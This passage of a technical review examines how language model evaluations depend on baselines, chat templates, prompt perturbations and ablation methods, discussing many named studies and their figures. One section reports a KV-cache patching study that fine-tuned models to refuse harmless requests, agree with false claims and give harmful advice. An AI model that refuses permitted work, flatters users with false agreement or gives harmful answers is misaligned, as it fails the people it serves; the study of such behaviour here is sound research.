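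Shao and colleagues keep both gains in the February 2026 revision of their paper. They also warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in capability, and that random rewards often fail to help Llama and OLMo models. They attribute the gains from random rewards to a step in the training algorithm that limits how far token probabilities can move. This step can strengthen habits the model already has, even when rewards carry no information. One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math is reasoning by writing code without running it, and the share of replies that did this rose from 65% to over 90%. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause of the gains as unresolved and gives contamination and the strength of the base model as rival explanations.

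### What a worked example or a format reward recovers

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test because it uses the same evaluation for the base and trained models. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single problem raised its MATH-500 score from 51.0% to 79.2%, a gain of 28.2 points. Putting that problem and the model's own solution in the prompt, without training, raised the score to 75.4%, a gain of 24.4 points. The average over six mathematics benchmarks was 22.4% for the base model, 37.4% with the example in the prompt and 40.2% after training.

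Together with the scores above, this gives a wide range of baselines for one set of weights on one benchmark.

| Set-up for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without further training | MATH-500 accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 0.0% | Liu and colleagues |
| Baseline in *Spurious Rewards* | 49.4% | Graphcore Research |
| Qwen template | 50.6% | Liu and colleagues |
| Four worked examples | 61.6% | Liu and colleagues |
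| The critics' baseline | 64.3% | Graphcore Research |
| Bare question | 69.0% | Liu and colleagues |
| One worked example, solved by the model | 75.4% | Wang and colleagues |

A developer whose trained model scores 79% could report a gain of 79 points or of 4, depending on the row.

Wang and colleagues also tested how much a model gains by learning the format alone. They trained the 1.5B model with a reward for any answer the scoring program could read, whether right or wrong. Its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 65.0%, compared with 73.6% when the reward required a correct answer. The format reward therefore produced about three quarters of the gain. On AIME 2024, a much harder competition with 30 problems, accuracy rose from 6.7% to only 8.3% with the format reward, but to 17.1% with the correctness reward. The AIME figures are noisy because there are so few problems, but they suggest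 that format explains less of the improvement on hard problems.

A judge model that accepted correct answers outside the box gave the 1.5B model a starting score of 35.8%, almost the same as the program's 36.0%, so unread answers were not the main reason the score was low. About 40% of the outputs ended in repetition, which can prevent a model from reaching an answer. Rescoring stored outputs, as Lyu did, can't fix this failure, so a researcher has to run the base model again with a better prompt.

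### Giving every model the same practice

A researcher can train every model on the task before testing it, instead of searching for each model's best prompt. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, credit Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt with this approach, called train-before-test. In the original version, the researcher fine-tunes every model on the same examples. According to Wang and Heckel, this makes model rankings more consistent across related benchmarks and removes apparent gaps between older and newer models.

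The supervised version needs suitable examples, which are hard to find for some benchmarks. AIME has no official training set, and MMLU's consists largely of reading comprehension. The choice of data can also change the result. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, its MATH-500 accuracy varied by more than 16 points.

Their alternative uses reinforcement learning in two stages. The model first trains on one problem with a known answer, which teaches it the form of the task. It then writes 32 replies to each test question, and the training program rewards the replies that agree with the most common answer:

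r(yᵢ) = 1 if a(yᵢ) = mode{a(y₁), …, a(y₃₂)}, otherwise 0

Here a(yᵢ) is the final answer in reply yᵢ. If 20 of the 32 replies give 7, those 20 earn the reward whether or not 7 is right. The second stage therefore uses the test questions but not their correct answers. It should help most when the model's most frequent answer is already right, and it can reinforce an error when that answer is wrong.

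Several checks support the method. Across a range of open models, the correlation between rankings on GSM8K and on MathQA, a multiple-choice set, rose from 0.58 to 0.91 after practice. Changing the single labelled problem moved MATH-500 accuracy by less than a point. When Wang and Heckel let models practise on half of MATH-500, accuracy was almost the same on the other half, so the models had not simply adapted to particular questions. The procedure took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test on GSM8K with a small Qwen model, compared with 32 times for the supervised version.

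They applied the procedure to Qwen2.5-Math base models and to versions that other groups had post-trained for reasoning. In the original papers, the post-trained 7B models led their base model by 27 points on average. After practice, the lead almost vanished, and the base model beat several of the post-trained ones. The exceptions were models such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of a stronger model. A 3B Llama model showed the same pattern. The published MATH-500 scores were 0.6% for its base version and 50.0% for its post-trained version. After practice, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%, which reduced the gap from 49.4 points to 5.8.

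Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. But they took the "before" scores from other groups' papers and measured the "after" scores themselves, so part of the 27 points may have disappeared because the set-up changed. The trained Llama model's score fell by almost 4 points after practice, which suggests the two set-ups differ. A cleaner test would score every model before and after practice in Wang and Heckel's own set-up.

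### Potential ability and the released model

The practice is a form of post-training. Its first stage resembles the one-problem training that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 28 points in Wang and colleagues' experiment. If a base model catches up after such practice, the original post-training may have been easy to reproduce, but it still changed how the model responds to questions.

That change is real for users. In Wang and Heckel's test on hospital cases, Gemma-3-1B chose the right diagnosis 21.9% of the time before practice and 42.3% after it. A clinic that downloads the model gets the lower accuracy unless it repeats the practice on its own cases. Train-before-test therefore measures a model's potential ability, whereas an ordinary test in the native format measures the model as released. A developer who claims that a training method improves reasoning should report the comparison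 after equal practice, but can use the ordinary test to support a claim that a product's behaviour improved.

A low score after practice does not prove that a model lacks the ability. When Wang and Heckel skipped the labelled problem and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on hospital cases by majority vote alone, the model diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its replies and scored 25%. They also note that majority voting is unsuitable for tasks such as writing code, where agreement between replies is a poor guide to correctness.

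### Whether base models aim at correct answers

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, raise a more basic objection to the "before" score. Pretraining rewards a base model for predicting likely text, so they argue that its wrong answers may not be failed attempts at right ones. They compare this to testing whether a tumour classifier can identify patients' sex from scans. If it identifies sex less accurately in older patients, that is not evidence of how a classifier trained to identify sex would behave.

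Chan and colleagues argue that even if developers choose good pretraining text, in which questions usually have correct answers, some of it will contain deliberate mistakes, as good textbooks do. After "Question" and "Answer", a likely continuation might be a wrong option followed by an explanation of the error. They found such worked examples of faulty reasoning in the pretraining data for OLMo 2. In supervised fine-tuning, however, the text after the assistant marker is always meant to fulfil the request, so they consider correctness a fair standard for post-trained models.

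Chan and colleagues add that a model can reach a correct conclusion by following simple patterns in text. For example, researchers have found a mechanism in language models that suppresses names that have already appeared twice and predicts the remaining one. Given the prompt "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", a rule that suppresses repeated terms would leave C, which is the logically valid conclusion, without checking validity. Chan and colleagues therefore warn against using base models to draw conclusions about reasoning in language models generally, including post-trained ones.

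This is a strong argument against treating a base model's low score as a measure of its ability, and it fits the jump from 0% to 69% when Liu and colleagues removed the R1 template. It is a less convincing reason to ignore high scores, because a model can't reach 69% on competition problems with free-form answers by guessing, though memorised solutions may account for some of the correct answers. The two training stages also differ less for models whose pretraining included chat data. Chan and colleagues assume that chat markers don't occur in pretraining text, but PLaMo 2's developers used theirs throughout pretraining. The argument is strongest for models like DeepSeek-V3-Base and weakest for Qwen2.5-Math.

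## Tests that perturb the prompt

A prompt perturbation test compares a model's behaviour on an original prompt with its behaviour on an altered prompt that has the same meaning. Let s(x) be 1 if the model answers prompt x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let x′ᵢ be the altered version of prompt xᵢ. Over n prompts, the average drop is

drop = (1/n) Σᵢ [s(xᵢ) − s(x′ᵢ)]

Gains and losses cancel in this average. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, then loses 15 of them and gains 15 others after a rewording, the drop is zero even though at least 30 answers changed. Researchers therefore also use the flip rate, the share of prompts on which the answer a(x) changes:

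flip rate = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[a(xᵢ) ≠ a(x′ᵢ)]

Both measures use the original prompt as the baseline, which can be misleading if a post-trained model receives that prompt without its chat template. A model that can only guess without the template would score about 25% on four-option questions before and after the prompt is changed, so it would look robust. With the template, the same model might fall from 75% to 65%. A low starting score can also inflate sensitivity when researchers report relative changes, because a four-point drop halves a score of 8% but lowers a score of 80% by only a twentieth.

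A faulty baseline can make damage to a prompt look like an improvement. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) adds typos, doubles letters or drops letters in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in benchmark questions. On MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options gives about 10%, Gemma-2-2B scored 7.35% on the clean questions and 22.17% with typos in a tenth of the words. Typos are very unlikely to triple a model's accuracy, though Kodavali and Singh count this result as robustness. When they altered the answer options instead, three of the four versions scored between 7% and 8%, like the clean run, so the runs with altered questions probably used a different set-up. Comparing those runs only with each other avoids the suspect baseline and gives a more believable result, with accuracy falling from 22.17% when 10% of words were altered to 20.75% when 50% were.

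### Screening résumés in two formats

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, ran a perturbation test with and without the chat template. They created 102 fictional candidates for 17 occupations, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified for each. They wrote each candidate's résumé as bullet points and in four other forms: wordier text, paragraphs, AI-polished prose, and text with errors typical of document extraction. A program rejected versions that changed the qualifications, leaving 505 of the 510 résumés.

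The model scored each résumé separately, and Chen and Xiao compared the scores of candidates for the same job. They define validity as the share of pairs in which the stronger candidate gets the higher score, so a tie counts as a failure. Their flip rate is the share of 1,000 comparisons in which the decision changes when both résumés switch from bullet points to another form.

| Measure and format | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
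|---|---|---|---|
| Validity, raw prompt | 0.622 | 0.321 | 0.287 |
| Validity, template | 0.781 | 0.551 | 0.576 |
| Flip rate, raw prompt | 0.357 | 0.363 | 0.363 |
| Flip rate, template | 0.296 | 0.285 | 0.456 |

The three models look equally unstable with raw prompts. With the chat template, the two Llama models change fewer decisions and Gemma changes many more, although all three are better at identifying the stronger candidate.

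Gemma's lower flip rate on raw prompts may come from ties. Choosing at random would give a validity of 0.5, so Gemma's validity of 0.287 means that it often scored the weaker candidate higher or gave both the same score. If it did at least as well as chance on the untied pairs, at least 43% of the pairs were ties. The same calculation gives at least 36% for Llama-3.2-3B. A pair that stays tied counts as stable, so a model that gave every résumé the same score would have a flip rate of zero and a validity of zero. The template may therefore have raised Gemma's flip rate by leading it to give candidates different scores. Chen and Xiao don't separate flips that involve ties from full reversals, so this explanation is untested.

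They conclude that the missing template explains part of the poor validity but not the instability. That seems right, since Llama-3.1-8B changed about 30% of its decisions even inside its template. But a flipped decision isn't necessarily an error, because the second decision may be the correct one. In about a fifth of the pairs, the two candidates are equally qualified, so a tiny change in score can flip the decision. The main comparison also mixes formats. Mistral-7B was tested only on raw prompts, so its flip rate of 0.414 can't be fairly compared with the rate of 0.296 for Llama-3.1-8B inside its template.

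### A sensitivity index based on probabilities

Accuracy doesn't distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from a model that gives a different wrong answer to each version of a prompt. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, therefore proposed an index that doesn't use the correct answer. Take N versions of a prompt, x₁ to x_N, and let yⱼ be the model's reply to xⱼ, with Lⱼ tokens. The sensitivity on this set is

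ψ = [1 / N(N − 1)] Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) · |log [P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ)]|

Each term measures how much a reply's probability changes when another version of the prompt replaces the one that produced it. The POSIX score is the average of ψ over all prompt sets.

The index depends heavily on how confident a model is. Suppose two models answer A to one version of a question and B to another. The first gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.6 and the alternative 0.4, so ψ is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The second gives them 0.99 and 0.01, so ψ is about 4.6. Both models changed their answer once, but the second scores about 11 times as high. Since post-trained models tend to assign very high probability to their own text, the index can rise after post-training even if the number of changed answers stays the same.

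Chatterjee and colleagues tested four base models and their post-trained versions on MMLU and on open-ended requests from the Alpaca dataset. They made 20 versions of each prompt with spelling errors, 20 with a different layout and 20 paraphrases. Layout here means the labels and separators in the prompt text, not the chat template. Each cell below gives the base model's score, then the post-trained model's.

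| Model | Layout, MMLU | Layout, Alpaca | Paraphrase, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.120 → 0.809 | 0.202 → 0.164 | 0.252 → 0.660 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.106 → 1.048 | 0.150 → 0.150 | 0.249 → 0.413 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.222 → 1.464 | 0.217 → 0.124 | 0.242 → 0.296 |
| OLMo 7B | 1.672 → 1.499 | 0.369 → 0.192 | 0.281 → 0.633 |

Post-trained models were mostly less sensitive to layout, but all four were more sensitive to paraphrases of open-ended requests. A single figure for "prompt sensitivity" would hide this difference.

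The starting prompt also affects how sensitive a model appears to be to layout. Adding one worked example cut the Mistral base model's sensitivity on MMLU from 1.222 to 0.200, but cut the post-trained model's only from 1.464 to 1.387. Most of the base model's apparent sensitivity therefore came from a prompt that didn't make the task clear enough. Training data also affect sensitivity. A Llama 2 model fine-tuned on FLAN, a collection with many multiple-choice questions in varied layouts, had a sensitivity of 0.229, far below that of both the base model and Meta's chat model.

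### Conflicting results on post-training

Two more recent studies have findings that seem to conflict on whether post-training makes models less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested 50 open models and found that almost all the post-trained ones were less sensitive than their base models. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, found that conventional instruction tuning, which computes the loss only on the reply, often made models more sensitive. For Llama 3 8B, this happened with all three training datasets they tried.

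Qin and colleagues measure changes in how words jointly affect the answer. They mask some of the words in a question and record v, the log-odds of the correct answer. For a pair of words, the joint effect is

I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

and a longer formula of the same kind covers larger groups. They then compare these effects under two layouts. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" hardly altered the joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" (0.62 to 0.61). The effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06. The metric averages the relative changes on a scale from 0 to 2, where a change of sign counts as 2. The 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75.

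| | Qin and colleagues | Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Released base and post-trained models | Five base models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves |
| Main prompts | Multiple-choice questions in five plain layouts | 5,000 Alpaca requests with typos, new layouts and rewordings |
| Metric | Changes in the joint effects of words on the correct answer | POSIX, based on the probabilities of the model's own replies |

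The studies don't directly contradict each other. For small layout changes to multiple-choice questions, the 2024 results also mostly favoured post-trained models. The choice of prompts can't fully explain the difference, though, because Qin and colleagues found the same advantage when they paraphrased open-ended requests. The metrics probably explain some of the rest. POSIX gives more weight to a changed answer when the model is confident, whereas Qin and colleagues rescale the effects within each prompt. Their metric can also be high when a user would notice no change. Even where the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important joint effects changed substantially. Neither study compares models with and without the chat template, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference would remain in native formats.

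In the 2025 study, conventional tuning gave the least sensitive model in only one of 15 combinations of base model and dataset. This is weak evidence against conventional tuning, because the study also tested 34 other ways of weighting the prompt and the reply in the loss, so one in 15 is no worse than chance. The comparison with the base models is better evidence.

Kodavali and Singh also report that post-trained models are more robust, based on a test of instruction-following. But their alterations changed the instructions themselves, for example by replacing a ban on commas with a ban on semicolons. One altered prompt requires all lowercase letters and then forbids them. So the test measures whether a model can follow a different instruction rather than its robustness to wording. They also added typos to MMLU questions, which keeps the task the same, and those results are evenly split.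 With typos in half the words, post-trained Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B lost slightly less accuracy than their base models, while post-trained Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B lost more.

*When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) compared Qwen3 models before and after fine-tuning them to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Choi measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of performance across paraphrased instructions. Fine-tuning reduced it by 54% to 71% in the 1.7B and 4B models. The 8B model was already much less sensitive, and its change was indistinguishable from zero. The study tested fine-tuning for a single task rather than general post-training, but it shows that the effect can depend on model size.

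The result can also depend on how answers are scored. In a second task, on product searches, the 8B model appeared to become more sensitive after training when it wrote its answer freely, but not when Choi compared the likelihoods of the two permitted labels. More than 99.8% of the written replies contained a valid label, so unreadable answers can't explain the difference.

Higher average accuracy is poor evidence of robustness. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) concludes from a review of research that standard instruction tuning raises average performance but leaves most of the sensitivity to prompts. It cites a test in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompt and about 55% with its best. Training aimed at robustness helps, but Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, still found a gap of 40% to 57% of performance between the best and worst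 prompts.

### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these tests. It alters the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways. The first changes words, with edits such as typos, deleted function words and split words. The second adds five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt. The third adds context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and the fourth paraphrases the question. A judge model checked 2,400 of the riskiest word changes and found only five that removed information needed for the answer.

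The table gives the drop in score, in percentage points, from the clean prompt to the worst alteration in each group, when the prompts contained no worked examples. The last column gives the gap between the best and worst scores in a group, averaged over the four groups.

| Model | Word changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
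| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 12.7 |

Word changes had the most consistent effect, lowering every model's accuracy by 6 to 10 points. A typical user's typos would cause smaller drops, because these figures come from the worst of six alterations and the default typo setting can affect about half the words. Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues note that a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by standardising them.

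The largest drop probably occurred partly because the scoring program couldn't read some of the answers. Romanou and colleagues told the models to reason freely and put the final letter inside an answer tag, and their program read only that tag. With quotation marks around the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 43.5% to 21.9%, and this drop is the source of the study's headline figure of about 21%. With worked examples, it fell from 33.1% to 10.7%. Guessing among five options would give 20%, so if the readable answers in the second case were at least that accurate, nearly half of the replies or more had no readable answer. The model may still have been able to solve many of those questions.

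Code-writing tests produced a clearer failure of this kind. When Romanou and colleagues split words in the prompt, models copied the stray spaces into their programs, writing "numbe r" for a variable name. These programs failed even when their logic was sound. This matters to anyone who wants working code, but it is weak evidence that the stray spaces harmed the model's reasoning.

A single alteration changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any change of order, and some models were nearly tied on clean prompts, such as the two 70B Llama models, which were less than two points apart. The rank correlations are more informative. Adding spaces around punctuation produced a ranking that correlated at 0.91 with the original, while padding with quotation marks or line breaks lowered the correlation to between 0.63 and 0.67. If padding makes some models omit the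 answer tag more often than others, part of that reordering reflects compliance with the format.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in correctness, Y, into two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The second part comes from questions that a model answers correctly in some versions and wrongly in others. Suppose a model gets one question right in all four versions and another right in two of four. The variance between questions is 0.0625 and the average variance within them is 0.125, so two thirds of the total comes from the prompt. In Brittlebench, this share was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Because each prompt was run only once, the share includes random variation between runs. It also includes answers that the program couldn't read. The share falls when a benchmark mixes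 very easy and very hard questions, so it depends on more than the model's sensitivity to the prompt.

### Varying content and format separately

A better test would cross the wording of the question with the format around it. The researcher puts the original question and a reworded one into both a raw prompt and the model's own chat template, keeping the template text identical for both wordings. For format f, with A as accuracy, the effect of the rewording is

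drop(f) = A(f, original) − A(f, reworded)

The difference between drop(chat) and drop(raw) is how much the template changes sensitivity to wording. This is the four-cell design with two wordings in place of two sets of weights. A separate test keeps the wording fixed and changes only the layout, such as the separators or padding.

Researchers should report each drop or flip rate with the accuracy on the original prompt and the share of readable answers in every condition. For comparisons such as the résumé test, they should also report the share of ties. Flips are easier to interpret when divided into right to wrong, wrong to right, and one wrong answer to another. If the model samples its replies, running the original prompt twice shows how often answers flip by chance alone.

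If a baseline is near or below chance, researchers should fix it before interpreting any change from it. In the résumé test, Gemma's validity of 0.287 on raw prompts would have failed this check, so its flip rate of 0.363 would not have counted as evidence that it was as stable as Llama-3.1-8B.

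## Tests that replace a model's internal states

A researcher can keep the prompt the same and change the activations that the model computes from it. In ablation, the researcher replaces the activation of one component and measures how the output changes. The component may be a neuron, an attention head (which moves information between token positions) or a whole layer. In activation patching, the replacement comes from another run, usually on a different prompt. If the output hardly changes, researchers often conclude that the component matters little for the task. That conclusion depends on which input they treat as normal and which inputs supply the replacement activation.

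### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Resample ablation inserts the activation that the component had on another input, drawn at random from a reference set. Mean ablation inserts the average over such a set:

μ_ref = (1/N) Σᵢ a(x′ᵢ)

Here a(x′ᵢ) is the component's activation on the i-th of N reference inputs. Replacing a(x) with μ_ref removes only the difference a(x) − μ_ref. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) adds that the reference inputs should ideally match the test input in token position and template.

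Mean ablation therefore removes only what varies across the reference set. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) illustrates this with a task in which GPT-2 must complete a sentence about two people with the right name. If the reference set contains the same sentences with other names, mean ablation removes the information about which name belongs there but keeps the signal that a name comes next, while zero ablation removes both.

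Miller and colleagues also studied a toy model whose algorithm they knew exactly. One of its connections carried only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The connection is necessary under zero ablation and unnecessary under resample ablation, and both results are correct. Choosing whether to ablate connections or whole components can also change a published number. An earlier study proposed a set of GPT-2 components for the name task, and ablating everything else preserved 87% of the model's preference for the right name. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median for the same measure was well over 100%.

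### Web text or chats as the reference set

A researcher who ablates a component of a post-trained model can replace its activation with its mean over web text or its mean over chats. In an invented example, the component averages 2.0 on web text and 6.0 on chats, and its activation on one chat input is 6.5.

| Replacement | Value inserted | Amount removed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Web-text mean | 2.0 | 4.5 |
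| Chat mean | 6.0 | 0.5 |

The amount that the web-text mean removes has two parts:

a(x) − μ_web = [a(x) − μ_chat] + [μ_chat − μ_web] = 0.5 + 4.0

The first part is specific to this chat, and the second is the average difference between chats and web text. Substituting the chat mean tests how the component responds to this message, while substituting the web-text mean also tests how it responds to being in a chat. If the component mainly marks the input as a chat, substituting the chat mean will make it look unimportant. The 4.0 may also reflect differences in topic and style, so a researcher who wants to isolate the template's effect needs another reference set containing the same messages without the template.

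No published study appears to have ablated the same components of a post-trained model with both the chat mean and the web-text mean and compared the results. *TuCo* (2025) provides indirect evidence that the choice could matter. It describes a measure of how much fine-tuning contributes to a model's response. A randomly chosen chat scored higher on this measure than a randomly chosen web text 93% of the time in the post-trained Gemma 7B, and nearly always in three post-trained Llama models. This supports treating chats and web text as different reference sets, but it doesn't show how much any one component's mean would differ between them.

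Park and colleagues come closest to testing the choice of reference set. They tested whether certain attention heads in a small DeepSeek reasoning model were important for competition mathematics. In a pilot with mean ablation, removing five "reasoning" heads lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, and so did removing five heads identified in the model before its reasoning training. They explain that a faithful reference set is hard to build for this task because the prompts differ in length, meaning and stage of reasoning. They used zero ablation for their main tests and interpreted the results only as the effect of removing the heads completely.

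The choice matters less if a component's mean is close to zero on both kinds of text. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the drops in accuracy from zero and mean ablation. The two sets of drops had a correlation of at least 0.988 in five of the seven models, all with mean activations close to zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means were often further from zero. However, the study averaged over all units in all layers, so large positive and negative activations could cancel, and a near-zero average doesn't establish that each component's own mean is near zero.

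*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests whether removing the components found for one task harms that task more than others. The study included base and post-trained models and reached the same conclusions with zero and mean ablation. A broad comparison like this may well be less sensitive to the replacement value than an estimate of one component's importance.

### When the replacement adds information

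An ablated model may perform worse because it has lost information or because the inserted value misleads it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls these effects deletion and spoofing. Spoofing can make the model process the input as if it were a different one, or combine signals that never occurred together in training. Replacing a component's activation in a chat with its average over web text could create such a combination, because the other components still signal that the input is a chat.

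To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant that harmed performance least. For a typical GPT-2 component on the name task, this constant caused 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. None of these replacements depends on the input, so they all delete the same information. About two thirds of the damage from mean ablation must therefore have come from the inserted value. The best constant also depends on the inputs used to find it, so researchers must still choose between web text and chats.

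Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to measure how misleading a replacement is. They asked four post-trained models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with a version of the opposite truth value. Let a(x) and a(x′) be a component's activations on the two versions, m their midpoint and v the inserted value. The dose is

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / [a(x′) − a(x)]

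A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 moves it to the midpoint, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite statement. Suppose the chat input in the invented example contains a true statement, and the component's activation on the false version is 5.5. The midpoint is then 6.0, the same as the chat mean, so replacing the activation with the chat mean gives a dose of 0 and removes the information about truth. Replacing it with the web-text mean gives a dose of 2(6.0 − 2.0)/(−1.0), or −8. This moves the activation eight times as far from the midpoint as the false statement would, although the researcher only meant to remove the component's contribution.

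Even a well-balanced reference set can have this problem. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation reached a dose of 5.1 in absolute value because some pairs of statements produced very similar activations. Resampling from the same task gives a dose near 1 or near −1, depending on whether the other statement has the same truth value. The models were post-trained but received raw prompts, so typical doses may differ inside a chat template.

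Later components can also compensate for an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) resampled the output of one attention layer in a 7B model, using 15 other prompts as donors. A later attention layer then contributed more to the model's preferred answer, so the total effect understated the ablated layer's importance. Results varied considerably between donors, so a single resampled run is unreliable. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensation comes from opposition that exists before the ablation, rather than from a response to damage. Of the 81 later units they tested, 52 already counteracted the ablated signal in proportion to its strength, so weakening the signal also weakened the opposition. If they are right, the choice of reference set affects how much later units compensate as well as how much information the ablation removes.

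### Swapping stored attention states

The replacement can also come from another model. In an attention layer, the model computes a key and a value for each token. Later tokens use the keys to determine how much weight to give each earlier position, and the values determine what they receive from it. Software stores both in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. In a standard transformer, earlier positions can affect later ones only through these keys and values.

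Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, swapped this cache between a model and a fine-tuned version of it. They call the unmodified model "base", but "original model" is clearer because all three of their models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B) were already post-trained. They fine-tuned each model separately on 12 behaviours with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the existing weights unchanged. They computed the loss only on the replies.

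The swap can be done in either direction. If the original model writes the reply using the fine-tuned model's cache and the new behaviour appears, the cache is sufficient to produce it. If the fine-tuned model uses the original model's cache and the behaviour disappears, the fine-tuned model relies on its own cache to produce it. Loos and Eberle swapped the cache entries of all prompt tokens except the last, of the whole prompt, or of both the prompt and the reply. They used 43 to 150 test prompts and sampled 20 replies to each.

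| Trained behaviours | Original model with the fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model with the original cache |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions: answering in German, writing in lowercase, refusing harmless requests, showing reasoning when told not to | Mostly appear | Mostly disappear |
| Dispositions: harmful answers after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice; agreeing with false claims | Appear to a substantial degree, once the swap includes the last prompt token | Mostly disappear |
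| Capabilities: converting shipping records to a house format, parsing requests into labelled trees, transcribing Georgian and Hungarian words phonetically | Mostly don't appear | Mostly remain, if only the prompt's cache is swapped |

When Loos and Eberle repeated the German test with a range of LoRA learning rates, the original Qwen2.5 model, with its weights unchanged, answered in German 78% to 97% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache. Lowercase writing reached only about 48% in the same model. After training on bad medical advice, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 7.2% of the time, compared with 0.0% for the original model and 4.8% for the original model with the whole cache swapped. The record-conversion and parsing tasks stayed at 0% even at ten times the learning rate, while the phonetic tasks partly transferred.

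The difference between conventions and capabilities may depend on what the original model could already do. The original model can write German when asked, so the cache only has to trigger that behaviour. The house format and the parsing labels appeared only in the fine-tuning data, so the original model could not have learned them. This explanation fits Loos and Eberle's suggestion that fine-tuning sometimes acts like steering written into the prompt's activations. They also cite work in which caches trained for the purpose matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. A cache can therefore carry a capability, even though ordinary fine-tuning put little capability there.

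### The positions that matter

To locate the effect, Loos and Eberle extended the swap one token at a time. After k positions, they measured how close the mixed model's next-token probabilities were to those of the two unmixed models:

s(k) = D_orig(k) / [D_ft(k) + D_orig(k)]

D_orig is the average KL divergence of the mixed model's probabilities from the original model's, and D_ft is the average divergence from the fine-tuned model's. A score of 0 means the mixed model matches the original, and 1 means it matches the fine-tuned one. The score doesn't measure how close the mixed model is to either one. A D_orig of 0.3 and a D_ft of 0.1 give a score of 0.75, and so do values of 3 and 1.

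In Qwen2.5, the scores for several conventions and dispositions rose sharply within the system prompt, especially at some template tokens, the word "Qwen" and the comma after it. The user's message added little. The template tokens between that message and the reply added a further shift, which was large for the dispositions. Qwen3.5 had no system prompt in these tests. With the cache swapped up to the end of the user's message, its scores for conventions and dispositions were only 0.02 to 0.17, so nearly all the shift came from the last nine template tokens. Other researchers have also found features specific to chat models that are active at template tokens.

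Loos and Eberle point out that the influential tokens were identical in every training sample, whereas the user's messages varied. They suggest that fine-tuning can store a behaviour at positions where the tokens are always the same. This is plausible because a change at those positions can affect every reply during training. But the final template tokens also come immediately before the reply, which could also explain their influence. If Loos and Eberle are right, training with many different system prompts and templates should make the effect less concentrated at these positions.

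### Ablating the template by accident

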